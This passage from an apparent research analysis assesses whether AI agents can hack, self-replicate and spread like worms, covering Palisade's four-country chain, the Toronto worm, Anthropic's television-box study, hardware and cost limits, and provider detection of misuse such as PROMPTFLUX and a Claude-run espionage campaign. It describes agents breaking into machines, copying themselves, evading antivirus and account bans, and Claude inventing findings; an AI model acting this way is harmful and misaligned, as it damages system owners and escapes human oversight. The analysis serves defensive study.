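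The researchers also ran a chain without saved machines or any restart between steps. They rented four computers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian one. It broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. When the researchers stopped the test, the last copy was running and could have continued.

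This chain is the clearest demonstration that the first two premises can both hold, step after step, with no human involved. But one successful chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. The researchers had also arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name, and every machine had a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The chain crossed national borders easily because the internet spans them, and it did not have to get past a security team.

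### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto with one at Cambridge, built something closer to an office network. Its 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) stood in for servers, workstations and small connected devices such as cameras. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. It started on one machine without a map of the network or a list of its security flaws, and it used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers did not name the model, to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm.

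In an average run, the worm found 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged about five generations, and two runs reached seven. Because the worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt, the researchers checked each machine directly for signs of a break-in and a running copy, as well as using the worm's logs. This makes the counts more trustworthy than counts from the logs alone.

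The much-repeated figure of 73.8% is the share of discovered flaws that the worm exploited, not the share of the network. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) reported that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of the network, and the paper itself makes the same mistake. The worm's average of 23.1 successful exploits is 73.8% of the 31.3 flaws it found on average, but only 70.0% of the network's 33 machines. The paper's other headline figure, 61.8%, is a share of the network, because the worm put copies of itself on 20.4 of the 33 machines.

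Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine worked. Most failed attempts followed a sensible plan but had a mistake in the code, such as a punctuation error. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy of itself. If all the machines had been equally difficult, two independent attempts on each would have captured 69% of them, and five would have captured 94%. The worm captured 70% in a week, so some machines were probably much harder than others, though it may also have run out of time.

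The researchers also tested whether the model was only repeating attacks it had seen in training. They added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended, and gave the worm access to published information about the flaws. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. An owner who takes weeks to install a patch could therefore be exposed to such a worm even if the flaw is new.

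### Which copies could run a model

Most of the 20.4 copies could not have run a model, because only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the others, the worm installed its agent program, which sent requests to a model elsewhere. A copy on a camera could attack other machines, but only while it was connected to a machine that could run the model. This design lets the worm reach weak devices, so the number of infected machines overstates the number of self-sufficient copies.

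In the week-long runs, the worm did not install the model even on those five machines. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated networks at once, so every copy used a shared pool of models that was ready from the start. They tested installation separately on machines with real GPUs, where the worm installed and started a working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They argue that the shared pool does not exaggerate how far the worm spread, because a copy without its own model could use an existing one, but they accept that it may have made the worm faster than if it had started with a single GPU.

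The Toronto tests provide good evidence for each part of the process, but none of the week-long runs required the worm to run its model on captured machines. Palisade's four-country chain ran its own model at every step, but against easier targets. Neither study shows a worm spreading through a varied network while relying entirely on captured machines for its computing power.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The number of copies at first grew roughly linearly, whereas the growth equation for ordinary worms predicts exponential growth at the start. The shared pool may have held the copies back, or 33 machines may be too few for exponential growth to show. A network this small cannot establish whether growth would stay linear on larger ones. If it did, an AI worm would be far less dangerous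 than its ability to copy itself suggests, since a thousand copies would spread no faster than ten.

### Planted flaws and missing defenders

Every target in the Palisade, Toronto and June 2026 Fudan tests had at least one flaw that an agent could use. On a real network, many machines have the latest patches and sensible passwords. If only one machine in ten has a usable flaw, and the worm spends as long on machines without one as on vulnerable machines, its contact rate falls to a tenth. It would then take about fifty days, rather than five, to reach half of the vulnerable machines. In practice the agent might give up on well-protected machines sooner or spend even longer on them, but none of these tests measured that.

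Guan and colleagues reply that they planted the kinds of flaws that real attackers rely on, including reused passwords and old, unpatched software. The worm did not need any flaw unknown to the software's makers. This justifies their choice of flaws but not how many they planted, and they say plainly that the density was artificial. The worm might do nearly as well on a neglected network as it did in the laboratory, but it might never get past the first machine on a well-maintained one.

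The Toronto network also had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and nobody watching for intruders, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers deliberately didn't make the worm hide, and it produced regular patterns of activity that a monitoring system could look for. They argue that these limits apply to their prototype and not to this type of threat, and that defenders should not count on those patterns because a real attacker could tell the same model to hide. A worm could be less noisy than theirs, but nobody has tested how well it would hide. The possibility is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the worm would survive on a monitored network.

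*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading AI systems on simulated company networks, some of which had defences. The agents exploited real flaws in websites, moved through internal networks and changed their attacks to get past protection on individual machines. But they set off warnings when defences were active, their results varied widely from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in. The paper calls them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". A worm depends on such long sequences because it has to break in, install itself and start again many times.

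However, in 2026 some AI agents left their test environments and entered real outside systems, a pattern Axios describes in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Scarce flaws and active defenders would together hold a worm back much more than either would alone. In the Toronto tests, 44% of attempts gained control and 88% of those led to a copy, so about 39% of attempts produced a copy. If each copy keeps attacking until a defender catches and removes it, with the same chance of being caught on every attempt, defenders would have to catch more than 39% of attempts to shrink the outbreak, which would require them to be very alert. But if only one machine in ten has a usable flaw, just 3.9% of attempts produce a copy, and catching one attempt in 25 is enough to stop the outbreak from growing.

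## What hardware a copy needs: memory, transfer time and speed

Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful small model in Palisade's tests, ran on a single A100, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The A100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU that very few homes or offices have. How far an AI worm could spread therefore depends on how large a model ordinary machines can hold in memory, how long the weights take to transfer and how fast the model runs.

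### Fitting the weights into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in memory. The memory they need is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes each, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB. Rounding each weight to one of 16 values, a form of quantisation, reduces it to half a byte and the model to 13.5 GB, but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

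These figures are minimums. The machine also needs memory for its operating system, its ordinary work and the text the model is handling, which grows as a task goes on. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes trying to run models on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. A model with one billion weights should take up 500 MB at half a byte each, but the file was 768 MB and memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. A version with four billion weights should need 2 GB, but Saxton's script estimated that it would need 3.6 GB and did not load it, because the board had only 3 GB to spare.

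At half a byte per weight, a 9B model needs 4.5 GB for its weights alone, so it would not fit on a device with 4 GB of memory. The largest commercial models are far too large for such a device. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have more than five trillion parameters. At half a byte each, five trillion parameters would fill 2,500 GB, the entire memory of 625 such devices.

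### Sending the weights

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a 13.5 GB file is 108 billion bits. Uploading it takes 90 minutes at 20 megabits per second, a plausible speed for a home connection, though many are slower and some much faster.

| What has to travel | Size | Time at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 0.15 milliseconds |
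| 9B model, half a byte per weight | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes |
| 27B model, half a byte per weight | 13.5 GB | 90 minutes |
| 27B model, two bytes per weight | 54 GB | 6 hours |
| Five-trillion-parameter model, half a byte per weight | 2,500 GB | 11.6 days |

If each captured device sends the 13.5 GB file to one other device at a time, and every new copy starts sending as soon as it has the file, the number of copies doubles every 90 minutes at best. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, so a worm carrying a 27B model over these connections would spread more slowly than Mirai even if it broke in and set itself up instantly. Zhou and Freeman also consider having each copy download the weights from a public site. The sender's connection would then matter less, but the site's owner could remove the file.

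An office network that carries a gigabit per second could move the 13.5 GB between machines in the same building in under two minutes. Transfer time therefore hardly slows a worm that is already inside a company, though it seriously slows one spreading between homes. A transfer of that size may attract attention in either place.

### Running the model

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again. The speed of the memory therefore caps the speed of the output:

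tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights read for each token

Saxton's board generated about 13 tokens per second from its 768 MB file, so it was reading roughly 10 GB per second. At that rate, a 13.5 GB model could generate at most 0.74 tokens per second, even if the board had enough memory to hold it. An A100 with 80 GB of memory reads about 2,000 GB per second, so it could generate at most about 150 tokens per second from the 13.5 GB model.

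The board processed its prompts at about 37 tokens per second, nearly three times as fast as it generated text, because a processor can work on many tokens of existing text each time it fetches the weights. This helps an agent, which spends much of its time reading error messages and the results of its own commands.

Some models use only part of their weights for each token. The "A4B" in the name of Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B means about four billion of its 26 billion weights are active at a time. The processor fetches less data for each token, so the model generates text faster, but all 26 billion weights still have to be in memory because different tokens use different ones.

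### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman used this Gemma model to test whether very cheap hardware could run a capable model. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, each costing about $55 and containing 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, so they divided it by layers, the successive stages of a language model's calculation. Each box handled two layers, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The researchers also installed the model themselves, so it did not have to find or capture any of the boxes.

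The model ran on the linked TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-word page would take nearly half an hour. *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 差评, explains that much of the time was spent waiting, because each box had to wait for the one before it to finish. Linking boxes in this way adds memory but does not make a single copy of the model run faster.

A copy split across such a group also stops whenever one box drops out, unless another box holds the same layers and can take over. As a hypothetical example, if each of 15 boxes is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

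The study also scales the result up to Kimwolf, a botnet that had some two million devices at its peak, enough for about 133,000 groups of 15. 量子位 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens per second, equivalent to about 40 H100s, the data-centre GPUs that followed the A100. That total requires each group to generate 0.6 tokens per second. At the measured rate of 0.39, the total would be 52,000 tokens a second, or about 26 H100s by the same conversion.

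Either figure is tiny for two million devices, and even so it overstates what the botnet could do with a difficult task. A hundred thousand slow copies can attempt a hundred thousand separate jobs, but they can't combine to finish one long chain of reasoning quickly.

### Days to set up one copy

Since the study came out, two estimates have circulated of how long a copy on such boxes would need to set up another. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) gives 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B. 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) gives 71 to 150 hours for the 26B Gemma model spread across 15 boxes. They do not conflict, because they are for different models.

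Neither figure is the length of a real run. According to 爱范儿, the researchers combined the speed they had measured on real machines with the amount of computing the set-up task needs. The figures cover only the time to get a model running on a device the worm already controls. Finding and breaking into the device would take extra time.

At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma times of 71 and 150 hours correspond to about 100,000 and 210,000 tokens. If the 9B model needs a similar number, its 28 to 51 hours imply a speed of about one token per second. That is plausible, since memory as fast as that on Saxton's board would limit a 4.5 GB model to at most 2.2 tokens per second.

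Nearly all of the delay comes from how slowly the model runs. Sending a 9B model takes 30 minutes at 20 megabits per second, which is less than 2% of even the shorter estimate. Faster home internet would barely speed up the spread of a worm on television boxes.

The 26B model would take longer to replicate than the setup time for one device suggests, because a second copy needs 15 more devices. If each device took 71 to 150 hours to set up, a group of 15 would need 44 to 94 days to assemble another group. The real time could be much shorter if the devices were identical, since most of the work goes into solving the problems of the first one.

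### Whether a small model can do the work

爱范儿 describes four stages of replication in the study: finding a target, gaining control of it, setting up inference on it and continuing from that machine. An ordinary worm has no equivalent of the third stage. The agent has to make a long series of correct software choices for a machine it has never seen, and one unsolved error ends the attempt.

Zhou and Freeman tested this stage on nine types of hardware, including Nvidia's small Jetson boards, a Mac, and a PC with an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming graphics card. Qwen3.5-9B had to install and run another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on eight of the nine. This strongly supports the claim that an agent can adapt where ordinary malware would fail, although a single success on a type of hardware doesn't show that the agent would succeed reliably.

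A second experiment measured reliability. Each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the previous one's code and short notes, including a record of what had failed. The first generation succeeded in 45% of attempts, and generations two to six succeeded in 61% to 84%. The researchers also let the small model query Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger hosted model, for advice. This made no difference, because the small model often could not come up with the right questions.

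The researchers ran the full process on an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They planted the worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The smaller open-weight models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence.

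Four successes in five trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The machines were also similar, so once the agent had solved the set-up on one, the rest were probably easier. Varied hardware was tested in a separate experiment, and the complete process has not yet been tested on the variety of machines that a real worm would encounter.

As in Palisade's runs with hosted models, GLM-5.2 did not copy its own weights. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model, on each machine. GLM-5.2 is too large for the kind of device that the network imitated. A worm confined to television boxes would have to rely on the small models that failed.

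### The objections, and what the study concedes

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, dismissed the study in a post on X that Nolan quotes. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still did not demonstrate what its headline suggested.

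The instruction to spread is realistic for a deliberate release, as it was in Palisade's tests. The open access is a much more serious problem, because the eight-machine test provides almost no evidence about premise 1, breaking in. Zhou and Freeman concede this in the study. As Saxton reports, they call the results an upper bound for that reason, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

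Open access is more realistic for television boxes than for a bank's servers. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, points out that many cheap connected devices ship with default passwords and go years without an update. Kimwolf's operators found millions of weakly protected devices. Kurtzer is right that the test did not measure how often an agent gets in, but for the worst-protected household devices the true rate may be close to the upper bound.

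In an interview with 张 (2026), in *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播*, Wang says that such worms have very limited ability to spread for now and do not yet call for a serious response, though he does not consider the long-term warning alarmist. The same article cites Chandrasekaran, a University of Illinois professor, who thinks the greatest current threat is people using AI to strengthen their attacks, not AI systems getting out of control. This criticizes how many people read the study, but it does not address deliberate release.

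Saxton draws the opposite conclusion about hardware, writing that computing is no longer the hard part, but his test supports this only for a small model. His board ran a 1B model at a comfortable speed and kept controlling the house while its temperature rose from just 54 to 68 degrees. However, the model passed only six of his eight checks. Told that it could control three devices and must refuse requests for any other, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. A model this small is far from able to manage a break-in followed by a difficult installation, and computing on a 4 GB device is still the hard part for models that might manage both.

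### Doubling times compared

The set-up estimates are consistent with the doubling time Zhou and Freeman expect, which is measured in days. If each copy of the 9B model sets up another every 28 to 51 hours, the number of copies doubles at that interval. The last column below shows how long 20 doublings, or about a million copies, would take if nothing slowed the worm down.

| Worm | Doubling time | Twenty doublings |
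|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Code Red, 2001 | 26 to 37 minutes | 9 to 12 hours |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes at first | 25 hours |
| 9B model on television boxes (estimate) | 28 to 51 hours | 23 to 43 days |

Researchers measured the first three in real outbreaks, whereas the last is calculated for a hypothetical worm. The calculation also favors the worm by assuming that every attempt succeeds. If only 45% succeed, as in the first generation of the notes experiment, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the average time for each new copy rises to between 62 and 113 hours. At an 84% success rate, it is 33 to 61 hours.

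Even the fastest of these versions would take more than 20 times as long to double as Mirai did. Defenders had minutes to respond to Slammer and hours to respond to Code Red, but they would have weeks to respond to such a worm. Restarts and unplugged devices would also hinder it far more than they hindered Slammer.

On better hardware, the three steps of Palisade's four-country chain took about 54 minutes each. If every copy of a worm worked at that pace and kept spreading after its first success, the number of copies would double about as fast as it did for Code Red or Mirai. But the worm would need a supply of vulnerable machines with 80 GB GPUs and fast connections, and there are far fewer of these than of the cameras and routers that Mirai infected.

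### The forecast for the end of 2026

According to the study, no model is yet both small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to complete the whole process. Zhou and Freeman put the size limit at about 30 billion parameters when several devices share the model. To estimate when a model will meet both requirements, they used ECI, an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Open-weight models below 30 billion parameters have gained about 13.7 ECI points a year. At that pace they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and the researchers think small self-replicating models may be possible soon after.

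Halving the rate of progress would delay the date when small models catch up by only a few months, from the end of December to March 2027. At the historical rate of 13.7 points a year, they would gain about three points between the study's publication in mid-October and the end of December, so the forecast implies that they were only about three points behind at publication.

The weaker assumption is that a small model that matched GLM-5.2's score would also match its success in the eight-machine test. 虎嗅网 notes that the index does not measure how often attacks succeed. Luo and colleagues compared 19 models and found that general ability correlated strongly with breaking in. But the small models here failed at putting many steps together without a mistake, and two models with the same average score can differ a good deal in that ability.

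Palisade's results from earlier in 2026 make the forecast more believable. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion limit, completed the process with its own weights months before Zhou and Freeman reported that small models could not. It also succeeded more often than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. The two findings are compatible because Palisade counted a single copy on one powerful machine, while the Anthropic test required the agent to work its way through a network of imitation household devices.

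With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed. It would be confirmed if a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer reached all eight machines about as often as GLM-5.2 did. That would show that such a model is capable enough, but not that it can do the same work on the television boxes themselves, at 0.39 tokens per second. No experiment in the study ran the complete process on real boxes.

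### Limits that shrink and limits that stay

Some of these limits are physical and apply however capable the agent is. The time needed to transfer a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection, and a memory chip can deliver data only so fast. A model split between computers in different houses also has to wait for signals to travel between them for every token. How much these limits slow a worm depends on the size of the model and on the hardware.

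The size of the model needed is shrinking fastest. If a 9B model could do what now takes a 27B model, the memory, the transfer time and the minimum time to read the weights for each token would all fall to a third. A more capable model would also make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens for each set-up. Quantisation offers less room for further savings, because storing each weight in half a byte already cuts the model to a quarter of its published size, and further rounding does increasing damage to accuracy.

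Household hardware improves too, but unevenly. A television box with 16 GB of memory could barely hold a 13.5 GB model, and it would need faster memory as well. If its memory were no faster than that of Saxton's board, the model would write at most 0.74 tokens per second, and 100,000 to 210,000 tokens would take at least 37 to 79 hours. New chips also reach the worst-protected devices slowly, because those are often old devices their owners have forgotten.

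Some homes already have hardware that is fast enough. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it can hold the 13.5 GB model and generate up to about 75 tokens per second. The same set-up work would take 22 to 47 minutes on this card, less than the 90 minutes needed to send the weights over a 20-megabit connection, so faster home internet would considerably shorten the time a worm needs to copy itself between gaming PCs.

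Such machines are scarce. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, emphasises that the Toronto worm could use the graphics processors of the computers it captured, but even on that test network, few machines counted as having one. In the growth equation, requiring a good graphics card makes N much smaller, while a worm that can run on any television box has a much smaller β.

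## Paying for the computing: hosted, rented or stolen

Few ordinary machines can run a capable model at a useful speed, so a rogue actor's agent needs a source of computing power. It can send requests to a hosted model, run an open-weight model on rented machines, or run one on machines it has taken over. Premise 3 holds if at least one of these options provides enough computing power for the agent to keep operating.

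### Hosted models

Providers of hosted models usually charge for each token of text the model reads or writes. Agents read a great deal because they resend their instructions and notes with each request. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests for every target. To use invented figures, if an agent makes 300 requests per target, each of 20,000 tokens, at $2 per million tokens, one target costs $12 and a hundred cost $1,200, which a criminal group could easily afford.

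For an attacker using a hosted model, the provider's ability to see the traffic is a bigger problem than the bill. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and the group broke into a handful of its targets. Its sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

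A worm that doubled every day would have made about a thousand copies in those ten days. But if every copy depended on those accounts, the bans would have cut them all off from the model, however well hidden they were on victims' machines.

The campaign also had human supervisors, which a worm would lack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude worked alone for one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and two to six hours extracting data, before a person reviewed the results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. If a worm wrongly recorded a copy as working, nobody would be there to correct the error.

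Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations that needed fewer people. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to a provider. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks. The owner of a stolen key pays for the computing, and the activity at first appears to be the owner's. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

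Both cases weaken the idea that a provider can quickly cut off an attacker. Three weeks is three times as long as one of the Toronto team's test runs. But both cases involved small groups working through a limited list of targets. Thousands of copies sharing one key would run up a far larger bill, so the key's owner or the provider would probably notice sooner.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that some state-linked groups try to keep a supply of accounts so that a ban on one does not end their access. Google recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure these accounts share, because banning them one at a time achieves less.

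Using a hosted model can also expose the rest of an operation. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Google's Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), this exposure helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

None of this shows what share of misuse providers catch, because they can describe only the cases they found. Anthropic also chose notable cases rather than typical ones. It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that had not yet been released, and all of them failed. The best hosted models therefore seem considerably harder to misuse than the rest, at least for the groups that were detected.

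### Malware that depends on a hosted model

PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, is the closest known example to a worm that uses a hosted model. It tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, and one version prompted Gemini to rewrite its entire code every hour so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program was still experimental and could not break into a device or network. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the assets behind it and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's refusals.

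APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used another program, PROMPTSTEAL (also known as LAMEHUG), against Ukraine to collect documents and information about computers. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose weights anyone can download, but the malware accessed it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, probably using stolen access codes. A host can cut off an attacker's access even when the model's weights are public.

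MalTerminal may be the oldest example. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an outsider remote control of a computer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that there is no evidence anyone deployed it, and that it relied on a service address OpenAI deprecated in November 2023. Malware of this kind can stop working when a provider retires an old service.

The more malware relies on an AI model, the less it can do after losing access to it. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from the model, so it would have nothing to run. PROMPTFLUX would no longer change its code, and antivirus software could learn to recognise the last version. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses Gemini to operate the phone's screen. It would lose that ability but could still give its operators remote access. These predictions are based on how the programs work, not on observations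 of infected machines.

PROMPTSPY's operators can send new API keys to already infected phones, so revoking one key might stop the malware only temporarily. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in the Play Store.

Defenders can search for API keys stored inside programs. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that a search of a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, found more than 7,000 containing keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers found the MalTerminal malware by also searching for instructions written for a language model. Once defenders find a key, the provider can revoke it.

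### The price of rented machines

Anyone who can rent a suitable GPU can run an open-weight model without asking its developer. Palisade's most successful small model ran on one A100. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an A100 from the rental company Massed Compute at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour in October 2026.

Prices for the faster H100 vary more. An index of completed rentals from specialist cloud firms stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The largest cloud companies charge much more. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from Amazon, or $6.88 per GPU, and at $88.49 from Google.

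The table multiplies some of these prices by the lengths of published runs.

| Run | GPU-hours | A100 at $1.35 | H100 at $2.74 | H100 at $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours, the longest unsupervised stretch in the espionage examples | 6 | $8 | $16 | $41 |
| Palisade's four-country chain, 2 hours 41 minutes on four machines | 10.7 | $14 | $29 | $74 |
| Seven days on one GPU, as long as a Toronto run | 168 | $227 | $460 | $1,156 |
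| Seven days on eight GPUs, for a larger model | 1,344 | $1,814 | $3,683 | $9,247 |

Only the run lengths come from the experiments and the espionage case. The spies used Claude, which nobody can run on a rented GPU, and the Toronto team shared 30 GPUs among several simulated networks, so one GPU might not have been enough for a whole run. Renting all 30 for a week at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $13,800, which is a safe upper limit for one network. A long run by a single agent therefore costs between a few hundred dollars and about $13,800, which would stop very few of the people who might want to try it.

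Rent becomes a constraint as the worm grows. If every copy needed its own H100, a thousand copies would cost $460,000 a week. The attacker could spend less by having many copies share a few rented GPUs, but these could handle only a limited number of requests an hour, and the outbreak would again depend on a company that can switch off those GPUs.

Cloud firms decide who may rent their computers. They commonly ask for a payment card and a verified phone number or email address, and limit how many powerful GPUs a new account can use. For large or long contracts, they may examine the customer's business and check export rules. Many also look for signs of fraud, such as a new account that suddenly uses far more computing than expected. Some firms are much stricter than others.

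A simulated identity check stopped the models in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, but a person or organisation that deliberately releases an AI can complete the check for it. In that case, identity checks matter mainly because they leave a record. The hosting firm has payment details, login addresses and network logs, and can often preserve the machine's contents for investigators. It generally doesn't inspect what its customers run, so it may learn of an attack only when a victim complains about traffic from one of its addresses.

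### Whether a new infection costs nothing

Guan and colleagues argue that stolen machines remove the attacker's costs altogether. Their worm is designed to run on its victims' hardware, so they put the cost of each additional infection at zero. Conventional worms already came close to this. In their view, the change is in tailoring an attack to one target, which used to take hours of an expert's time and so led attackers to concentrate on valuable targets. If tailoring is free, a small company or a town's water utility becomes worth attacking, if only as a base for the next attack.

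The claim is correct as accounting, because the victim, not the attacker, pays for the hardware and electricity. It excludes the cost of building the worm, as a marginal cost should.

However, theft saves less money than claimed. If one rented H100 could have powered a Toronto run, each of the average 20.4 copies would have cost about $23. Even with all 30 GPUs, each copy would have cost under $700. Tailored attacks have become cheap mainly because a model does the expert's work, whoever owns the processor. But when the computing is stolen, no provider can close the account, and the attacker's budget no longer limits the size of the outbreak.

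Computing power is scarce even when it is free. Only five of the 33 machines on the Toronto network counted as having a GPU. If the worm captured those as often as the others (61.8%) and the model installed as reliably as in the separate test (68.8%), an average run would have ended with about two captured GPUs running the model for about 20 copies of the worm. The week-long runs relied on the researchers' own GPUs instead.

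A worm that runs on captured GPUs grows at a rate that depends on how many of the machines it infects have a usable one. Let a be the number of machines the worm can infect per day with each captured GPU, and g the share of those machines that have a usable GPU. While targets are plentiful, the worm's supply of GPUs grows at the rate ag, so it doubles every 0.69/(ag) days. If a is 1 and every machine has a GPU, the supply doubles in about 17 hours. With the Toronto network's share of 15%, it doubles in 4.6 days, and with a share of 1%, in 69 days. A fixed supply of GPUs, like the one the researchers provided, limits the worm to a steady number of new infections per day, which may be why the Toronto worm's growth looked roughly linear.

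Owners also take their machines back. If the worm loses a share γ of its captured GPUs per day, the growth rate falls to ag − γ. With a at 1 and g at 15%, losing a tenth of the GPUs each day lengthens the doubling time to about 14 days. If only 5% of machines had GPUs, the same losses would make the worm's supply of GPUs shrink.

Owners are more likely to notice unauthorized use of good GPUs than of most other hardware. An H100 rents for about $66 a day at the October price, so a company that finds one busy with unknown work has a reason to investigate. A customer who rents one may see the extra use on a bill. The owner of a gaming PC may notice the fans running or a game slowing down. Cheap television boxes get almost no attention, but a capable model barely runs on them.

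Illicit cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of how long attackers can keep stolen computing, because criminals have spent years running demanding software on other people's machines. In 2020 the security company Guardicore described Vollgar, a campaign that took over thousands of database servers a day, largely for mining. About 60% of the servers stayed infected for only a short time, but almost 20% did for more than a week, some of them for more than two weeks.

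These figures suggest that a slow worm would have more trouble spreading than a fast one. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a 9B model running on television boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up its next copy. If owners responded as quickly as most of Vollgar's victims, it could often lose its machine before it finished. Palisade's copies took about 54 minutes per step, so a day on a captured server would allow many attempts. Stolen hardware is also easier to use for mining than for running an agent, because even a weak processor can mine a little for as long as it runs. An agent needs a machine that can hold its model, and it loses unfinished work if it loses that machine.

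### Open weights and the gap to the frontier

A provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only because the model runs on the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model can still train it to refuse harmful requests, but Guan and colleagues point out that such safeguards do not constrain someone who fully controls the machine running the model.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. In Palisade's self-replication tests, Qwen3.6-27B had by mid-2026 passed the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but was far below that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts it roughly three to seven months behind, although Qwen had an easier task because the Claude models had to install much larger weights. If the lag stays this short, a provider's controls on a new hacking ability mainly give defenders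 several months to prepare.

General rankings may also understate what small open-weight models can do. Earlier studies dismissed models that fit on one GPU as too weak for serious attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that these models reason well enough but lack knowledge, and that their worm's software filled much of that gap by supplying relevant information at each step. The results fit that explanation, but the worm was still unreliable, succeeding in 44% of its attempts on an undefended network.

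Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This is probably harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, because the model never learned the material. But hacking relies heavily on general skill at programming and solving problems, which developers want to improve. The Toronto worm also exploited flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, so a model isn't strictly limited to the attacks it learned about in training.

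## Getting from an office network to the controls of a power or water plant

An agent that has taken over an office computer at a waterworks can read the email and the bills, but it cannot yet start or stop a pump. To satisfy Premise 4, it must reach the systems a service depends on and do serious harm there. The hardest way to do this is to control equipment deliberately, for example by opening a chosen circuit breaker. Attackers have done this with ordinary software, and in the best-documented cases they prepared for months or years. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents could do some of the same work in hours.

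### From the office to the pump

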